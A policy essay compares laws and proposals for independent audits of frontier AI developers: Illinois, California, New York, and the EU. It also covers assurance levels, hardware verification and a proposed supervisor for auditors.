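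How much an auditor can check depends largely on what the developer has promised. If the developer states in its framework that a filter screens every request for help with biological weapons and that the company keeps flagged conversations for two years, the auditor can test both claims. If it states only that it uses appropriate safeguards, the auditor has little to test. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise less. The act limits this by listing subjects that every framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, and detection of safety incidents.

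The requirements mention access control only for model weights. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. This presumably includes the weights of a closed model that the company serves but doesn't distribute. The requirements also imply safety filters, which are measures to reduce risk, and logs, since a company can hardly detect incidents without records.

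The act does not cover ordinary serving faults. A router that sent the nurse's paracetamol question to a weaker model might harm her patient, but it would not endanger 50 people in one incident. The act also does not cover companies that only resell models or serve open-weight models trained by others, although researchers have found unexplained differences at providers of this kind.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version before final passage, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The word "materials" plainly covers a log file, but there may be disputes over tests, such as sending requests from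 ordinary accounts or trying to open a conversation without permission. The auditor will have to argue that the word covers these too.

No state body licenses the auditor. The act calls for demonstrated competence and for audits that follow generally accepted standards, but AI auditing, unlike accounting, mostly lacks such standards. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the engrossed text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to please the developer.

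Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The engrossed text exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. However, it gives officials no clear right to demand one. Officials who see only the redacted copy cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure.

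The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, bad publicity will probably deter developers more than the fine.

A yearly audit can also miss temporary faults. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 lasted about 44 days. If an auditor spent six weeks a year testing the live service, starting at a random time, the tests would have about a 24 per cent chance of overlapping with a fault of that length. If they didn't overlap, the auditor would have to find the fault in old records, which requires the company to have kept the right ones.

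### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. They regulate the people who check AI systems but do not require any developer to hire them. SB 53, the state's earlier law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish risk frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires annual independent audits.

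AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, auditors submit their qualifications, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedure, but they do not have to pass an examination. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

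The rules of conduct are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who held a significant role in the audited area of the client's business in the past year. Every report must list material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This could be the law's most useful rule, because a hospital that learns the auditor never saw the live router will know not to rely on the report for routing. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

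An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Licensed accountants can meet the main independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects. SOC 2 auditors already work under those standards, but if the accusations in the Delve affair are true, the standards did not prevent hundreds of worthless reports.

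SB 813 creates a more selective category of verifier. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must by 2028 develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must show their expertise, methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Designated organizations report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to report what they found at any particular company.

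*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this "a first-in-the-nation framework". Under an earlier draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, but it also prevents them from shifting the burden of proof onto injured people by finding a lenient verifier.

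### New York's law and the Commission's powers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Levi and colleagues say the act covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in New York's amended act, so Levi and colleagues may be describing the act before its amendment.

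Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do this, so the developer neither chooses nor hires them.

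A developer that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission much more leverage than Illinois has. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every developer each year or publish its findings.

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure, which implies control over who can access them. The act also requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not for general-purpose models as such. The Commission could still ask for a chatbot's request logs if it needed them to judge compliance with another duty.

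| Law | Who is covered | Who approves and pays the checker | Access the law compels | What the public sees | Serving, logs and access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody approves; the developer pays | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Security of unreleased weights named; filters and logs implied |
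| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | The state registers; the client pays | None | The auditor's registration details | Implied if the law being audited requires such controls |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek state designation | The state designates; the assessed company may pay | None | The state's criteria for designation | Not named |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No annual audit | None for an independent auditor | The developer's framework | Implied by what the framework covers |
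| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission evaluates or appoints experts | Documents, information, the model and source code | No duty to publish evaluations | Cybersecurity named for the most capable models; routing and request logs implied at most |

Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a promise to engage outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Federal legislation by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan is still a draft. A federal law could affect the Illinois audits, because the engrossed Illinois text lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits. Congress could also override state laws altogether, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed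 state regulation of AI developers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A law can require an audit without specifying how confident the auditor must be in its conclusions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make the required confidence explicit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor relies less on the company's word at higher levels and examines the whole organisation, including systems the public never uses.

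AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments at the time of the proposal, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

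The table compares what each level would require if a developer claimed, "Every request is screened and logged." The requirements are one reasonable reading of the levels, and the periods are only illustrative.

| Level | Access and scope | Time | What the auditor still takes on trust | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One public service; selected documents and log extracts | Weeks | The company's description of its system, and that the extracts are genuine | Test requests that appear in the log with a filter score |
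| AAL-2 | Live settings, staff interviews, and internal as well as public use | Months | The company's own counters and its list of systems | A match between every request number at the gateway and in the log, and a review of ways to bypass the gateway |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems and data centres, with little reliance on company staff | All year | The hardware makers, and that no important site is missing | Attestation that every model server accepts only screened and logged requests, with request counts that the company does not control |
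| AAL-4 | Everything that could run the model, including sites the company has not declared | Continuous | As little as possible, and never one company or device alone | An independent inventory of chips, tamper-resistant monitoring and several separate ways to detect hidden use |

Suppose an auditor at AAL-1 finds that the system screened and logged all 300 test requests. The auditor still could not rule out that the system misses up to 1 per cent of requests, or that the company recognised the test accounts.

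Matching every request number, as is done at AAL-2, removes the sampling error for requests that pass through the gateway. The auditor would also look for routes to the model that bypass the gateway, such as an emergency login, a copy of the service in another company's cloud, or a research environment like the one OpenAI's agents used in July.

AAL-3 differs mainly in that the auditor no longer relies on the developer's measuring instruments. A cloud provider's traffic figures could replace the developer's gateway count. Remote attestation could show that each server had loaded software that refuses unscreened requests. The auditor would check this continuously, because a configuration might change after it passed.

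At AAL-4, the auditor also has to show that nothing is missing. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and the auditor's inventory accounts for 99.9 per cent of them. The missing 100 chips could run six copies of a model that needs 16 chips each, and nobody would screen or log the requests those copies answered. Even an inventory this accurate may therefore not be enough to support a claim that the developer screens and logs every request.

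Brundage and colleagues did not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible when they wrote. They recommend research funding and early trials at the leading companies. Their reason for wanting the higher levels is sound, but there is little point in legally requiring assurance that no auditor can yet deliver.

The Illinois act does not mention the levels. An audit under it could have a broader scope than AAL-1 because it must cover the developer's internal controls. But if the auditor mainly reads documents selected by the developer, the result will depend on trusting the developer as much as an AAL-1 assessment does. METR's access at Anthropic since October 2026 goes further than most earlier arrangements and may meet parts of AAL-2, but six people are unlikely to achieve AAL-2 across the whole company.

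Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. They propose constant monitoring of settings, extra reviews after incidents or new releases, and occasional thorough reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. This approach suits AI services better than a yearly audit. For example, a finding that every request is screened could expire as soon as the company changed its router, unless an automatic test confirmed the finding on the new version.

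### Hardware checks and international agreements

Researchers who study agreements between countries have to assume an even less cooperative subject than domestic auditors do, because a state could order a company to lie, build a secret data centre or threaten employees who talk.

In 2025, researchers including Mauricio Baker, who led the work, and Brundage proposed six largely independent ways for states to check such agreements. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. The researchers acknowledged that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

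A small monitoring device on the network cable of each group of model servers could help check the claim about screening and logging. It would record a fingerprint and a time for every message that enters or leaves, but not the message itself. An inspector would later pick some fingerprints at random, and the company would have to produce the matching messages with their log entries and filter scores. The company could not quietly drop a request from the log, because the device would already have recorded its fingerprint. If the messages are encrypted, the inspector would also need a way to confirm that the text the company produces is what the servers received.

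A device like this would have to be hard to tamper with. The company would have to trust that it didn't leak secrets, and the inspector would have to trust that the company hadn't altered it. The device would provide no information about data centres where nobody had installed one, so the proposal also includes people who might know about hidden sites.

Combining verification methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program showed that separate design does not guarantee this. Chip features and human informants probably share fewer causes of failure than those versions did, but a state that controls the chip factory and the police could interfere with both methods.

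Such methods would be excessive for most domestic audits. A state checking whether a chatbot company keeps its promises can compel staff to answer questions, punish false answers and inspect buildings, which no country can easily do to a rival. The monitoring devices might still be useful domestically, because automated counts would cost less than sending inspectors to every data centre.

### Private auditors, government inspectors or voluntary assessment

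Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, including non-profits, because the field changes quickly and they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff or speed. Private firms can pay specialists well and work in many countries. Citizen Portal reports that at an earlier hearing on AB 1405, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared such audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on.

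One objection is that a developer will choose a lenient auditor, as SOC 2 clients can. Supporters reply that a licensing body could require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before auditors go to work for developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend such safeguards and also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

Government inspectors avoid this conflict and can have legal powers that no private evaluator has. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access to source code, whereas METR can only report a refusal by Anthropic or withdraw.

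But governments often know less than the companies they inspect, as the FAA did about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Officials may also have their own interests. A government that uses a model for intelligence work, or whose leaders dislike the model's answers about them, is unlikely to judge it impartially. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for auditors free of political as well as commercial influence.

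Officials can exercise public authority without doing all the technical work themselves. The European Commission can appoint outside experts, and in Banbury a government agency set the work for specialists whom Huawei paid. Political interference is a harder objection to answer, though fixed terms for inspectors and publication of their findings would help.

Supporters of voluntary assessment argue that it is too early to make audits compulsory. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. Voluntary assessment also lets evaluators try new methods, and a company may be more open with evaluators it has invited.

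Bennett is right about the lack of standards, and the first Illinois auditors will face the same problem. But the lack of standards is a weaker argument against registering auditors, because clients already buy audits of uneven quality and registration at least records who did them. It also doesn't answer the main objection to a voluntary system, that companies with something to hide can stay out or withdraw unnoticed, as METR's report on four developers allowed.

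Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that customers and insurers will put pressure on companies that refuse. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require AI insurance and audits when they buy frontier systems, which would make an audit a condition of winning a valuable contract. Two of them work at the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in the demand for insurance. The Delve affair suggests that pressure from buyers has limits, since several large customers reportedly never read the reports they had asked for.

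Legislatures could sensibly require audits now for claims that auditors already know how to check, such as log completeness and access permissions. They could leave harder questions about model behaviour, such as deception, to voluntary trials until the methods improve.

### A supervisor for the auditors

To oversee licensed auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI version would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

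Suppose a firm reports that a developer logs every request. The supervisor could later open the firm's working papers, repeat some of its comparisons between gateway and log, and ask why it accepted the developer's explanation for any missing entries. The supervisor could also compare the firm's reports on different clients to look for identical findings.

Some evidence suggests that such inspections improve audits. Some countries long refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms that audited companies listed in the United States. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors in 2016 and found that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

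Supervision has not made financial audits reliable, however. The PCAOB's inspectors found significant deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2023. They select many audits for their risk, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but the finding is still poor after two decades of supervision. An AI supervisor would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers and auditors.

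California's new laws contain parts of this design. SB 813 allows the agency to suspend a verification organisation, and AB 1405 allows it to investigate complaints about an auditor. Neither law requires the agency to inspect a regular sample of completed audits. A complaints system helps only if somebody notices a problem and reports it, and the audited company has little reason to complain about a favourable report. Regular inspections would also cost money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the registration scheme.

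A supervisor could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Illinois's emergency agency will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could add audit fees to that charge and let the agency or a supervisor assign an auditor from an approved list. Developers would still pay for the audits, but could no longer reward or punish a particular auditor for its findings.
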